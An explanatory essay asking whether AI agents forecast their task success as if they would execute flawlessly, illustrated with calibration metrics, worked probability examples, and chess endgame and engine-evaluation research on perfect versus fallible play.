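# Do AI agents forecast their own success as if they would execute flawlessly?

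## Two meanings of a chance of success

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in many steps, using tools such as a file editor or a command line. A forecast of how the work will go helps users decide which tasks to leave to a person and which results to check. The easiest way to get one is to ask the agent for its probability of success before it starts. These forecasts tend to be too high. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found that every model they tested was overconfident about coding tasks. The agents may be misjudging their odds, or they may be estimating the odds of something other than what the user had in mind.

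Suppose an agent has a plan for moving a customer database to a new format and is asked how likely it is to succeed. It could honestly answer 90%, because the plan has a 90% chance of being right and a right plan succeeds if carried out correctly. This is the faultless-execution chance, the chance that the agent would succeed if it carried out every step of its plan without a slip. The agent could also honestly answer 49%, because it often mistypes a field name or leaves out a table somewhere in a long run of commands, and would finish about 49 of a hundred real attempts. This is the actual success rate, the share of real attempts in which it succeeds, slips and recoveries included. Chess has long had a similar distinction, since the result of a position under perfect play (its minimax value) can differ from the result that fallible players get.

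### Plans, slips and policies

The word "slip" comes from the psychology of error. In James Reason's account, as summarised in *Learning from errors and failure in educational contexts*, slips and lapses are failures to store or execute a plan that was good enough to reach its goal, while mistakes are errors in choosing the goal or the means. The difference between a slip and a lapse hardly matters for an agent, so "slip" can cover both. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction for language models, defining planning as deciding which steps to take and in what order, and execution as carrying them out. Models still made errors when the researchers gave them a correct plan to follow.

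Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies how agents learn from reward, offers a more exact way to put this. A policy $\pi$ is a rule, possibly with chance in it, for what the agent does in each situation. If success earns 1 and failure 0, the value $V^{\pi}(s)$ of a starting state $s$ is the probability that the task ends in success when the agent follows $\pi$ from there. The best achievable value is $V^{*}(s) = \max_{\pi} V^{\pi}(s)$. The actual success rate is $V^{\pi}(s)$ for the policy the agent really follows, typing errors and all. The faultless-execution chance is the value of a cleaned-up policy $\pi^{\circ}$, which makes the same plans and never slips. Leaving aside the odd slip that happens to help,

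$$V^{\pi}(s) \le V^{\pi^{\circ}}(s) \le V^{*}(s).$$

The last two are equal when the agent's plans are as good as any. When better plans exist, the agent's chance of success is below $V^{*}$ even with perfect execution, as with the database plan that is wrong one time in ten.

*On-Policy Learning*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, shows how far apart such values can be by comparing two learning methods on a small problem. Q-learning estimates what an action is worth if the agent acts optimally afterwards. SARSA estimates what the action is worth under the policy the agent is carrying out, which here includes some random steps. For the action "up" in the first state, Q-learning's estimate is 23.28, while SARSA's is 13.95 when 10% of the steps are random and 7.90 when 20% are. (These are sums of reward and can exceed 1.) "Up" is the best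 action for an agent that takes no random steps, but when 20% of the steps are random, "right" is worth more, at 9.27. An agent that takes that many random steps and still chooses by the optimal values will therefore choose the worse action in this state.

Researchers who score forecasts nearly always use "chance of success" to mean the actual success rate. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, writes the target as $c_t \approx P(Y = 1 \mid h_t)$, meaning that the confidence $c$ at step $t$ should match the probability that this attempt succeeds ($Y = 1$), given the history $h$ so far. This probability accounts for mistakes the agent might make. So does P(IS), the "probability that I succeed", which Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, define as the chance that an agent built on a given model completes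 the task.

### Twenty steps with a 3% slip at each

The figures for the database task come from a short calculation. Let $q$ be the probability that the plan is right, which is also the chance of success if execution is faultless. Let $n$ be the number of steps and $e$ the chance of a slip at each step. If any slip ruins the task, the actual success rate is $q(1-e)^n$. With $q = 0.90$, $n = 20$ and $e = 0.03$, this is $0.90 \times 0.97^{20} = 0.90 \times 0.54$, or about 49%. But agents do notice some of their slips. If the agent repairs a share $r$ of them, the chance of an unrepaired slip at each step is $e(1-r)$, and the success rate becomes $q(1-e(1-r))^n$. With half the slips repaired, this is $0.90 \times 0.985^{20}$, or about 67%.

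Multiplying in this way assumes that each step succeeds with the same probability, independently of the others, and that, before the allowance for repairs, the model never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues state both assumptions for their own version of the formula, which they use only for intuition, and their experiments contradict the constant error rate. The example shows what the two chances mean and does not estimate how often real agents make mistakes.

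Comparing an agent's forecast with its success rate doesn't by itself show why the agent is overconfident. An agent that states 90% and succeeds 49% of the time may be leaving out its slips. But an agent that never slips and whose plans are right only 49% of the time could produce the same numbers. Its fault would be overrating its plans, which presumably calls for a different remedy. An agent that forecasts 67% but cannot repair any errors would also be overconfident, even though its forecast allows for slips.

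### Three ideals that look alike

An agent that forecasts too high may be describing an ideal other than its own flawless execution. The most generous ideal is that someone could solve the task. A specialist with enough time could almost certainly move the database, however good or bad this agent's plan is. Some evidence suggests that models do reason about ability in such general terms. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, gave 20 models questions from six benchmarks and asked each model for a yes or no on whether it could answer. When two models disagreed about a question, the one that said yes did hardly any better, after adjusting for differences in the models' overall performance. They conclude that models know roughly what language models as a class can do but have little understanding of their own specific capabilities. The benchmarks consisted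 of questions and self-contained problems, so the result may not apply to long agent tasks, but it makes "solvable by a system like this" a plausible meaning of an agent's forecast.

A narrower ideal is the agent's best run, usually measured by pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ independent attempts at the same task succeeds. Pass^k is the probability that all $k$ succeed. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran 18 models 20 times each on 507 simulated business tasks such as refunds, booking changes and insurance claims. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded in 51.70% of single attempts. It succeeded at least once on 89.35% of the tasks, but in all 20 attempts on only 10.93%. Claude Opus 5 had the highest single-attempt success rate, 66.50%, and succeeded in all 20 attempts on 47.53% of the tasks. The share of tasks a model "can do" therefore depends heavily on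 whether one success is enough or the model has to be dependable.

A best-of-k result, the best among $k$ attempts at the same task, approximates the chance of success under faultless execution only where the agent's plan varies little between attempts. Take the 20-step example without repairs. If the agent makes the same plan for a given task every time, and that plan is right on 90% of tasks, four attempts give a best-of-k success rate of 86%, and further attempts push it towards 90% but never beyond. If the agent makes a fresh plan on each attempt, four attempts already give 93%, more than the 90% chance under faultless execution, because one attempt with a right plan can succeed even if the other three had wrong plans.

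### How to score a forecast

The base rate is the share of all tasks that succeed. Calibration means that stated probabilities match how often tasks succeed, so tasks given a 70% chance succeed about 70% of the time. Discrimination means giving higher probabilities to tasks that succeed than to tasks that fail. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a model that always states 0.7 and is right 70% of the time, which makes it perfectly calibrated but not useful.

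The invented forecasts below illustrate the difference. An agent attempts ten tasks. It succeeds on four of the first five and one of the last five, so the base rate is 50%.

| Forecaster | Forecast for tasks 1–5 (4 succeed) | Forecast for tasks 6–10 (1 succeeds) | Overconfidence gap | Expected calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
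| Sorted | 80% | 20% | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Sorted but high | 95% | 75% | +35 points | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Flat and high | 90% | 90% | +40 points | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.41 |

The overconfidence gap is the mean stated probability minus the actual success rate, in percentage points, and it is negative when the agent is underconfident. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the forecasts into bins and averages the distance between each bin's mean forecast and its success rate, weighting each bin by its number of tasks. The sorted but high forecaster is off by 15 points in one bin and 55 in the other, so its ECE is 0.35. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) note in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that ECE does not show whether the error is over- or underconfidence, so they also report mean confidence minus accuracy.

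AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, of one success and one failure drawn at random, the success had the higher forecast. AUROC is the share of such bets won, with ties counting as half, and random guessing would score 0.5 on average. In the table, the sorted forecaster wins 16 of the 25 possible pairs, ties 8 and loses 1, for an AUROC of 0.80. Only the order of the forecasts matters, so raising every forecast without changing their order does not change AUROC.

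The Brier score is the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. Lower is better, and the score improves with both calibration and discrimination. If the true chance of success is $p$ and the agent states $c$, the expected score is $p(1-p) + (c-p)^2$, which is smallest at $c = p$. For the 20-step task, stating 49% has an expected score of 0.25 and stating 90% has one of 0.42, so an agent that states its chance of success assuming faultless execution scores worse, even if its answer is sincere. The usual baseline is a forecaster that always states the base rate $\bar{y}$. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) gives this forecaster's Brier score as $\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})$. That is 0.25 when half the tasks succeed but only 0.16 when a fifth do, so a low score on very hard tasks does not by itself show forecasting skill.

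The flat forecaster is well calibrated, but it doesn't help a user who can delegate only five of the ten tasks choose which five. Although the sorted but high forecaster has a worse Brier score, it helps that user much more, because the five tasks it rates higher include four of the successes. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes this point with a code-reviewing agent that could work unsupervised on the half of its reviews it is most confident in, even if its percentages were off. Real models can also rank well while being poorly calibrated. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5 judged whether evidence supported a hypothesis. They reached AUROCs of 0.737 and 0.752, but their Brier scores were not significantly better than the base-rate forecaster's. Unlike the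 high forecaster, they were poorly calibrated mainly because they were underconfident.

Of these measures, the overconfidence gap most directly tests whether an agent forecasts as if it would execute flawlessly, but AUROC is also relevant. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of choosing the right plan on each of two tasks, one with 5 steps and one with 50. It has a 3% chance of a slip at each step and can't repair slips. An agent that ignores slips forecasts 90% for both tasks, but the actual success rates are 77% and 20%. Its forecasts are too high and also fail to distinguish the two tasks, and lowering them all by the same amount would not fix the second problem.

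### Five signs, each with another possible cause

If agents judge their plans correctly but forecast as if they would execute them flawlessly, their forecasts should be too high or, on short tasks, about right, because slips almost never help. Underconfidence on a sizeable class of tasks would count against this idea. But forecasts that are too high could also have other causes, such as training. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reviews evidence that the reward models used to train chatbots often give higher scores to confident answers, whether or not they are correct. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces inflated confidence statements to a small set of components inside the models that respond little to correctness, and adjusting only ten of them improved calibration considerably. Errors in a test can also make an agent look overconfident, because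 it may solve a task and be marked wrong by a faulty answer key. Rabanser and colleagues left out 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, because earlier work had found errors in them.

The gap should also grow with the number of chances to slip. In the example without repairs, it is 13 points for a task of 5 steps, 41 for 20 steps and 70 for 50. But longer tasks are usually harder in other ways too, and people's overconfidence has long been known to grow with difficulty. Michael and colleagues give the simplest explanation of this hard-easy effect, which is that confidence falls less than accuracy as tasks get harder. In one of their tasks, which involved no plan to execute, models guessed a person's age at death and gave the probability that the guess was within a set number of years. On the hardest version, they reported 34.2% on average when the true probability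 was 9.6%. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that three models' confidence was less sensitive to difficulty than people's. A convincing test would add steps while keeping each step equally easy. The hard-easy effect also complicates the search for underconfidence, because it pulls forecasts below actual success on easy tasks and could hide an agent's neglect of its slips there.

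If an agent's forecast leaves out slips, showing the agent its record of past attempts should lower the forecast. A forecast that already allowed for slips should change little. But almost any inflated forecast should fall when the agent sees its failures, whatever the cause of the inflation. If Moran and Whiting are right that models mainly have information about what models in general can do, an agent's own record supplies the missing information, whether or not slips are involved. Varying the kinds of failure in the record would help separate these explanations. Failures from sound plans badly carried out should lower the forecast of an agent that had ignored slips, while failures from bad plans should mostly correct an agent that had overrated its planning.

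An agent that expects no slips should forecast too little running time and too few tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), because it leaves out rework. In the 20-step example, the agent slips 0.6 times per task on average and repairs half of those slips. If each repair takes five extra steps, rework adds about 1.5 steps to the 20, or 7.5%. An agent that forecasts half of its real token use must therefore be getting something else wrong, unless its slips are far more frequent or take far more work to repair. Its forecast may be wrong about how much text a tool will return or how slowly a test suite runs. A few very long runs also raise the average running time, so an accurate forecast of the typical run falls below the average.

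Finally, if agents forecast as if they would execute flawlessly, their forecasts should match best-of-k results better than typical ones, since the best of several attempts is likely to be one in which little went wrong. But any upward bias could bring forecasts closer to best-of-k results, because these are never lower than typical ones. A researcher who picks $k$ after seeing the forecasts can also find a match for nearly any of them. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the standard estimate of pass@k from $N$ attempts with $C$ successes as $1 - \binom{N-C}{k}/\binom{N}{k}$. By this estimate, an agent that succeeds in 10 of 20 attempts scores 50% at $k=1$, 76% at $k=2$, 89% at $k=3$ and 96% at $k=4$.

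## Chess endgames where the correct result is known

To measure how far real players fall short of perfect play, a researcher has to know what perfect play would achieve. In chess, computers have worked this out for every position with only a few pieces left.

### Working back from the end of the game

In a hypothetical position, White must choose between a quiet move, a testing move and a gamble. Black has two possible replies to each, and the game then ends. A win for White scores 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0. After the quiet move, both replies lead to a draw. After the testing move, one reply draws and the other lets White win. After the gamble, one reply wins for Black and the other lets White win.

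The minimax value comes from working backwards. Black wants the lowest score, so the quiet move is worth 0.5, the testing move 0.5 and the gamble 0. White wants the highest of these, which is 0.5, so the position is a draw. In a longer game, the same calculation repeats, taking the lowest value wherever Black is to move and the highest wherever White is, until it reaches the position on the board. Nobody can do this for the whole of chess, which has about $10^{120}$ possible games according to *Study and improvement of search algorithms in two-players perfect information games* (Cohen-Solal, 2025).

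A program can work out the correct result of chess positions with few pieces. It lists every arrangement of the pieces and marks those that are checkmate. It then works backward, repeatedly marking positions from which a player can force a marked position. When it can mark no more, the remaining positions are draws. The resulting table, called a tablebase, gives the result of each position under perfect play and often the number of moves needed to win. Complete tablebases now cover all positions with up to seven pieces, kings included. *Op1*, the free chess server Lichess's announcement of a partial eight-piece tablebase, gives the number of legal seven-piece positions as about 420 trillion. There are almost a hundred times as many with eight pieces.

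Some wins in these tables are useless in practice. *Tablebase revelations* (2026) mentions one that takes 584 moves, but the rules let a player claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or pawn move.

### Blunders in 25 million endgame decisions

Researchers can use a tablebase to mark each move that people make in these positions as right or wrong. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) did this for about 200 million amateur games from the Free Internet Chess Server and about a million tournament games by the world's strongest players. It covered every position with at most six pieces, except those in which the player to move was already losing, since no move could worsen the result. This left 24.6 million decisions by amateurs and 880,000 by top players.

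They defined a blunder as a move that worsens the player's minimax value, by turning a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. An ordinary chess program would have been a less reliable way to identify blunders, because it may score one move higher than another when both lead to the same result, and it is hard to call the lower-scored move an error.

Their measure of a position's difficulty is the share of legal moves that are blunders, which they call its blunder potential, $\beta$. If a player has 20 legal moves and 15 of them throw away the win, $\beta$ is 0.75, and someone moving at random would blunder 75% of the time. Real players do much better than that. Suppose a player is $c$ times as likely to pick any given sound move as any given blunder. The blunder rate is then

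$$\frac{\beta}{c-(c-1)\beta}.$$

This formula roughly matched the data, with $c$ at about 15 for the amateurs and 100 for the top players. When half the possible moves are blunders, it gives a blunder rate of 6.3% for amateurs and 1.0% for top players. When 90% of the possible moves are blunders, the rates are 37.5% and 8.3%. Some of the difference between the groups may come from time pressure rather than skill, because most of the amateur games were very fast.

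Anderson and colleagues compared the influence of difficulty with that of skill, which they measured by Elo ratings computed from players' past results. A player rated 400 points above an opponent scores about 0.91 points per game on average, counting a draw as half a point. Blunders became rarer as ratings rose, but difficulty mattered more. Among amateurs rated 1200 to 1800, even the weakest blundered less often at a given blunder potential than the strongest did at a blunder potential 0.2 higher. Players rated 2700, who are among the best in the world, blundered more often at a blunder potential of 0.9 than players rated 1200 did at 0.3.

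Time had a similarly limited effect. In games with three minutes per player, the blunder rate hardly changed until a player had about ten seconds left, then rose steeply. Players who spent longer on a move blundered more often, presumably because people stop to think when they don't know what to do.

Anderson and colleagues also tried to predict individual blunders in a set of amateur decisions. Half of the decisions were blunders, so guessing would be 50% accurate. Measures of difficulty alone were 75% accurate, compared with 55% for the players' ratings and 53% for the time left. Adding ratings and time to the measures of difficulty did not improve accuracy. Ratings were more predictive when the decisions compared were all from the same position. In 25 positions with over 500 recorded blunders each, ratings alone were 62% accurate on average.

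In a few common positions, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones. In each of the published examples, the player to move had a forced win and could do no worse than draw, so they had nothing to gain by giving up the win on purpose. Anderson and colleagues offer no explanation. Perhaps stronger players rely on a rule of thumb that fails in these positions.

These results concern single decisions by people, but they suggest that a good forecast needs more than the player's strength, which is a weak predictor of whether the next move will be a blunder. People who know chess can partly recognize positions where a blunder is likely. In an online quiz, 720 participants saw pairs of positions and guessed which one the player had blundered in. They were right 69% of the time, compared with 79% for the statistical model.

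### From a forced win to a probability

Suppose Black defends perfectly and White has a forced win that takes ten more moves. Half of White's legal moves at each turn are blunders, and a single blunder lets Black draw. The minimax value is 1, a certain win. At the blunder rates given by the formula, an amateur wins with probability $0.9375^{10}$, or 52%, and a top player with probability $0.9901^{10}$, or 91%. If nine moves in ten are blunders, the top player's chance falls to 42% and the amateur's to 1%. As with the database task, multiplying the probabilities assumes that errors are independent. Skill can decide games even though it predicts single blunders so poorly, because a difference of five percentage points in blunder rate per move has a large effect over ten moves.

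Masters sometimes fail to win endgames that they could win by force. Lichess gives the example of a 1976 game between Tigran Petrosian and Viktor Korchnoi, which ended in a draw although the tablebase shows a win for White. Michael Adams and Hannes Stefansson also drew a 2023 game from a position that was winning for White.

A player can miss a win without blundering in this sense. In December 1978 the American grandmaster Walter Browne played two games with king and queen against the king and rook of BELLE, a chess program that had a tablebase for this ending. Haworth (2003), in *Reference Fallible Endgame Play*, goes through both games move by move. Browne started each game from a position where perfect play forces checkmate or wins the rook within 31 moves. In the first game he always had a forced win, but his inaccuracies added 27 moves to it. He could not complete it within fifty moves,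 and the game was drawn. He studied that game and tried again. This time his inaccuracies added only 19 moves, and he won the rook exactly on move 50.

Haworth proves that, with no limit on the number of moves, even a weak player who never gives the win away will eventually win with probability 1. Browne's inaccuracies kept him from winning the first game only because there was a limit. An agent with a fixed budget of time or tokens can likewise fail because of mistakes it could have fixed with a larger budget.

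A theoretical draw can offer good winning chances against an opponent who also makes mistakes, unlike the perfect opponent assumed so far. King, rook and bishop against king and rook is usually a draw with perfect play, but the defence is difficult. In *Rook and Bishop vs Rook*, the grandmaster Sadler (2017) collected 686 decisive games in which strong players reached this ending. He examined 81 complete games in which the defender's position was not already lost when the ending began. On average, the ending began at move 69 and the defender's position was lost by move 90, with forced mate 18 moves away. These figures show how quickly defenders go wrong, but they can't be used to estimate how often, because Sadler collected only decisive games.

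In an invented example, two top players reach a drawn ending in which only Black is at risk of losing. Black has to find 20 sound moves, and at each turn 80% of the legal moves are blunders. The formula gives a blunder rate of 3.8% per move, so Black makes all 20 moves safely in 46% of games. In the other 54%, White gets a forced win that takes 18 sound moves to complete. If White blunders 1% of the time, White wins 83% of those games and draws the rest. White therefore wins 45% of all games, even though the position's minimax value is a draw. White's expected score, the chance of a win plus half the chance of a draw, is 0.73 instead of 0.5.

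### Two kinds of optimal play

"Optimal chess" can mean two things. A minimax-optimal player never makes a move that worsens the theoretical result and chooses arbitrarily among the rest. A player who is optimal in expected score chooses the move with the highest average score against the actual opponent, taking that opponent's mistakes into account. The difference appears in the three-move game from the beginning of this section if the opponent might choose the wrong reply.

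| White's move | Minimax value | Chance that Black replies wrongly | White's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet move | 0.5 | 0% | 0.50 |
| Testing move | 0.5 | 40% | 0.70 |
| Gamble | 0 | 80% | 0.80 |

The minimax-optimal player has no reason to prefer the testing move to the quiet one, because both keep the draw. The gamble is the best move against this opponent, although it is a blunder by Anderson and colleagues' definition. But choosing it depends on knowing the opponent. If Black went wrong after the gamble only 60% of the time, the testing move would be better.

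In chess, a minimax-optimal player would choose at random among nearly all the opening moves, because nearly all of them are thought to preserve the draw, and a strong program would have little trouble drawing against it. By contrast, LeelaQueenOdds, a program trained to start without its queen against human opponents, wins most of its games from a position that is almost certainly lost under perfect play. Strong players who lose to it can easily beat Stockfish, one of the best programs in ordinary chess, when Stockfish starts without its queen.

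Programmers have long looked for alternatives to minimax that take the opponent's errors into account. Reibman and Ballard (1983), in *Non-Minimax Search Strategies for Use Against Fallible Opponents*, reported that in some situations their method helped at least as much as searching one move further ahead. Haworth added a set of model players, ranging from random to infallible, that a program can use to estimate an opponent's competence from the moves seen so far. In one position from Browne's second game, BELLE had two rook moves that the tablebase rated equally good. One would have prolonged the game more against a weak player, and the other against a stronger player. Haworth estimates that choosing such moves to suit Browne's apparent competence would have gained BELLE about a quarter of a move on average. Since Browne won on the last move available to him, even that might have been enough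 for a second draw.

### Where agents differ from chess players

Minimax assumes perfect play by both sides. Its value for a position can overstate White's real chances because it ignores White's errors, as in the ten-move win, or understate them because it ignores Black's errors, as in the drawn ending.

An agent repairing software has no opponent whose play could also be perfected. A compiler or test suite may cause it trouble, but neither adapts to make it fail. The faultless-execution chance is the agent's chance of success with its own slips removed and everything else unchanged. The chess equivalent is to correct White's play while Black keeps making the usual mistakes. In the drawn ending, perfect play by White alone would raise White's winning chances from 45% to 54%, whereas perfect play by both sides would reduce them to zero. An agent that neglects only its own slips therefore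 has no reason to forecast too low, but a chess player who relies on the minimax value, which assumes perfect play by both sides, may forecast too low.

Even perfect play by White alone overstates what flawless execution would achieve, because a tablebase corrects bad plans as well as bad execution. When a player throws away a win, the record does not show whether the player misjudged the position or released the mouse too early and made an unintended move. If White executed flawlessly in the drawn ending but kept any wrong plans, White's chance would lie between 45% and 54%.

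Software repair has no equivalent of a chess tablebase. Tests can show whether the finished program works, but no table lists which of an agent's commands made the task impossible for it to complete. Chess players also lack a tablebase for most of a game, because too many pieces remain. They have to rely on a program's numerical evaluation, which chess websites convert into winning chances with formulas fitted to the results of real games.

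## From a chess evaluation to a real chance of winning

Chess engines evaluate positions in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. A score of +100 originally meant that White had an advantage worth about one extra pawn. Engines now rely much less on counting pieces, and Stockfish's developers have tied its scale to results instead. At +100, the side with the advantage wins half the games when Stockfish plays against itself.

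### Searching over estimates

To evaluate a position, an engine looks some moves ahead, estimates the value of each position it reaches, and works backwards as in the three-move game, but from estimates instead of known results. It also skips most of the possible moves. In very deep searches, Stockfish considers an average of about 1.5 moves per turn, out of the 20 to 40 usually available, and it sometimes misses a short forced mate.

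Abramson (2013) points out in *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax* that this procedure "minimaxes estimated values" and does not estimate the minimax value. Suppose White has two moves, each worth exactly 0.5, and the engine's estimate of each is equally likely to be 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low, independently of the other. Each estimate is right on average, but the engine takes the higher of the two, which is 0.6 three times out of four, so its evaluation averages 0.55. With ten such moves, the evaluation would almost always be 0.6. On Black's turns the error goes the other way, but the two errors don't necessarily cancel out.

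Deeper search nevertheless improves play in chess. Abramson studied an artificial game in which looking further ahead sometimes made a program play worse. Two players take turns cutting up a board of ones and zeros and keeping one part, and the last remaining square decides the winner. Deeper search could hurt even though the program evaluated boards by counting the ones, which is fairly accurate, especially on small boards. In the cases Abramson tested, the problem disappeared when the program also recognized certain boards as forced wins. The problem may not arise in chess because many lines of play end early, in checkmate for example, which gives the search some exact values among the estimates.

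The same bias could affect an agent that drafts several plans, estimates each one's chance of success and reports the highest estimate. Its forecasts would tend to be too high even if it always carried out the chosen plan without error.

### What an advantage of one pawn is worth

Lichess converts an evaluation of $c$ centipawns into a winning chance with the formula

$$\text{Win\%} = 50 + 50\left(\frac{2}{1+e^{-0.00368208\,c}}-1\right).$$

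For an advantage of one pawn, the exponential term is $e^{-0.368}$, or 0.692, and the formula gives 59.1%. The formula gives each player 50% in an even position, which would mean that no games are drawn if these were chances of winning, so the result makes more sense as an expected score.

The constant comes from games between strong amateurs. According to *Lichess Game Analysis Model* (2022), the programmer who fitted it started with the 87 million games played on Lichess in June 2022 and kept only those with a time limit of at least eight minutes in which both players were rated 2300 or higher. The programmer also excluded very short games and those that ended when a player ran out of time or quit, which left 75,000 data points.

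Stockfish's own model gives separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss. They depend on the evaluation and on how much material is left on the board. For a standard amount of material and an evaluation of $v$ pawns, the probabilities of winning and losing are

$$W = \frac{1}{1+e^{(1-v)/0.199}}, \qquad L = \frac{1}{1+e^{(1+v)/0.199}},$$

and the rest is the probability of a draw. The value 0.199 comes from an update of September 2026, recorded in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026), for which the developers used two million games between recent versions of Stockfish. With an advantage of one pawn, Stockfish wins half of these games and draws nearly all the others, for an expected score of 75%. An even position has a 98.7% chance of ending in a draw.

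Grandmasters fall between these two populations. The blogger jk_182 found that Lichess's formula underestimated their results, and refitted it in *Expected Score of Grandmasters based on Evaluation*. From about 4,500 tournament games, jk_182 kept only those in which at least one player was rated above 2500 and the two ratings were less than 50 points apart. The new constant was 0.007545, about twice the old one.

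| Games used for the fit | Expected score at +0.5 pawns | At +1 | At +2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lichess players rated 2300 or more | 54.6% | 59.1% | 67.6% |
| Grandmaster-level tournament games | 59.3% | 68.0% | 81.9% |
| Stockfish against itself | 53.7% | 75.0% | 99.7% |

Stockfish almost always wins when it is two pawns ahead. When it is only half a pawn ahead, it scores lower than either group of people, because its opponent defends too well to lose.

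The rows are not strictly comparable, because the meaning of a centipawn has changed. According to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20221105-0815* (2022), Stockfish needed a 113-centipawn advantage to win half its games against itself in June 2020, and 167 in July 2022. The developers then rescaled the evaluation so that this advantage would be scored as 100 centipawns, some months after the games behind Lichess's formula were played. If a position's score went from 167 to 100 centipawns, the formula's estimate would fall from 64.9% to 59.1%, even with the same position and players. The September 2026 update changed the scale again, so a position previously scored at 78 centipawns now gets about 100.

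Even on a fixed scale, the conversion would depend on the players. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist who models chess players statistically, discusses this in course notes, the University at Buffalo's *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Tuesday* (2025). He sorted more than 100,000 positions by evaluation, all from games between players rated about 2000, and the average results followed a smooth curve almost perfectly. He warns that the data are less independent than they look because positions from the same game share a result. Players who were hopelessly behind still scored about 2.5%. But the curve's slope changes with the players' rating, so Regan asks whose win expectation to use.

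*Sliding Scale Problems* (2018) estimates that an extra pawn is worth about 150 rating points to players rated 2000, or an expected score of about 70%. Lichess's figure for players rated 2300 is only 59%, even though stronger players should make better use of a pawn. The two figures use different rating systems and engine scales, so a forecaster can't convert one to the other by adjusting for rating alone. *Depth of Satisficing* (2015) reports that the curve relating evaluation to expected score is only a little flatter when both players are weaker, but shifts strongly when one player is much better than the other.

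### Even positions with uneven results

A curve fitted to the right players can still be inaccurate for particular positions. *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal* (Park, 2026) examined 1,661 opening positions that Stockfish 18 scored within 10 centipawns of zero after a deep search. Lichess players had reached each position at least a thousand times in the first half of October 2025. Over the full month, these positions occurred 16.1 million times across nine million games.

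Park predicted White's score in each game from the players' ratings and the time limit. A position's skew is the average difference between White's actual score and this prediction. To test whether the skews were just chance, Park randomly divided the accounts into two groups and kept only games in which both players belonged to the same group. Park compared positions only with others from the same opening, since some openings may generally do better than others. For every extra point of skew in one group, a position had an average of 0.69 extra points in the other (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 0.74). Measurement noise lowers this figure, and correcting for it brings the figure close to 1.

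Most of the skews were small, with a median of 1.8 percentage points. In 71 positions, the skew was at least 5 points in the same direction in both groups. Reshuffling the data within openings would produce about 24 such positions. A player gains roughly 5 percentage points from a rating advantage of 50. Four positions had skews of more than 10 points.

The pattern held up well. October's skews predicted those of June 2026 with a slope of 0.90, and with a slope of about 1 in games between accounts not in the October analysis. A different engine also rated all but one of the positions as even. Stricter limits on the evaluation and deeper searches hardly changed the result. The slope fell to 0.56 when Park used only one position per game, and to 0.53 after an adjustment for accounts that generally did better or worse than their ratings predicted. Both slopes are outside the 0.05 margin Park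 had set for these checks, but still far from zero. The skews also appeared separately in blitz games and in somewhat slower ones, but there were too few long games to tell.

The player on the worse side of a skewed position took longer to move, which could mean that the position is harder for that side. But the player on the better side moved faster than players did in comparable neutral positions, which suggests that some had prepared the opening at home. Park's data cannot separate the two explanations. Someone who only wants to forecast results can still use the skew, as long as the same kinds of players keep choosing the same positions.

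For most positions, ignoring the skew makes a forecast wrong by about two points, but using the wrong population can cause a much larger error. With a one-pawn advantage, Stockfish's expected score is 16 points higher than that of the Lichess players. The populations also differ in how often they draw, which an expected score doesn't show. Draws made up 3.8% to 5.5% of results in Park's data, depending on the players' ratings, while Stockfish's model gives a 98.7% chance of a draw from an even position.

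### Converting the same advantage

*How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help* (Keren, 2026) compared Lichess players rated 1500 to 1520 with an engine of nominally the same strength, Stockfish set to a rating of 1500 and playing against itself. Keren measured White's advantage as an expected score, after adjusting Stockfish's estimates to fit the results of games between the weakened engines. The table shows the average final score in games where White had a given advantage at move 15 or 30, and the difference between people and engine in percentage points.

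| White's advantage | People, move 15 | Engine, move 15 | Difference | People, move 30 | Engine, move 30 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 2 points | 0.52 | 0.57 | 5 points |
| 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 6 points | 0.53 | 0.61 | 8 points |
| 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 7 points | 0.57 | 0.64 | 7 points |
| 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 8 points | 0.61 | 0.72 | 11 points |
| 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 9 points | 0.64 | 0.81 | 17 points |

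People scored lower than the engine in every comparison, by about 8 points on average. The difference was largest for the biggest advantage at move 30, where the engine scored 0.81 and people scored 0.64. A player who used the engine's results to forecast their own would be overconfident by 17 points there. The engine's scores differ from the advantages in the first column by up to 8 points, so those labels are approximate, but this does not affect the comparison between people and the engine.

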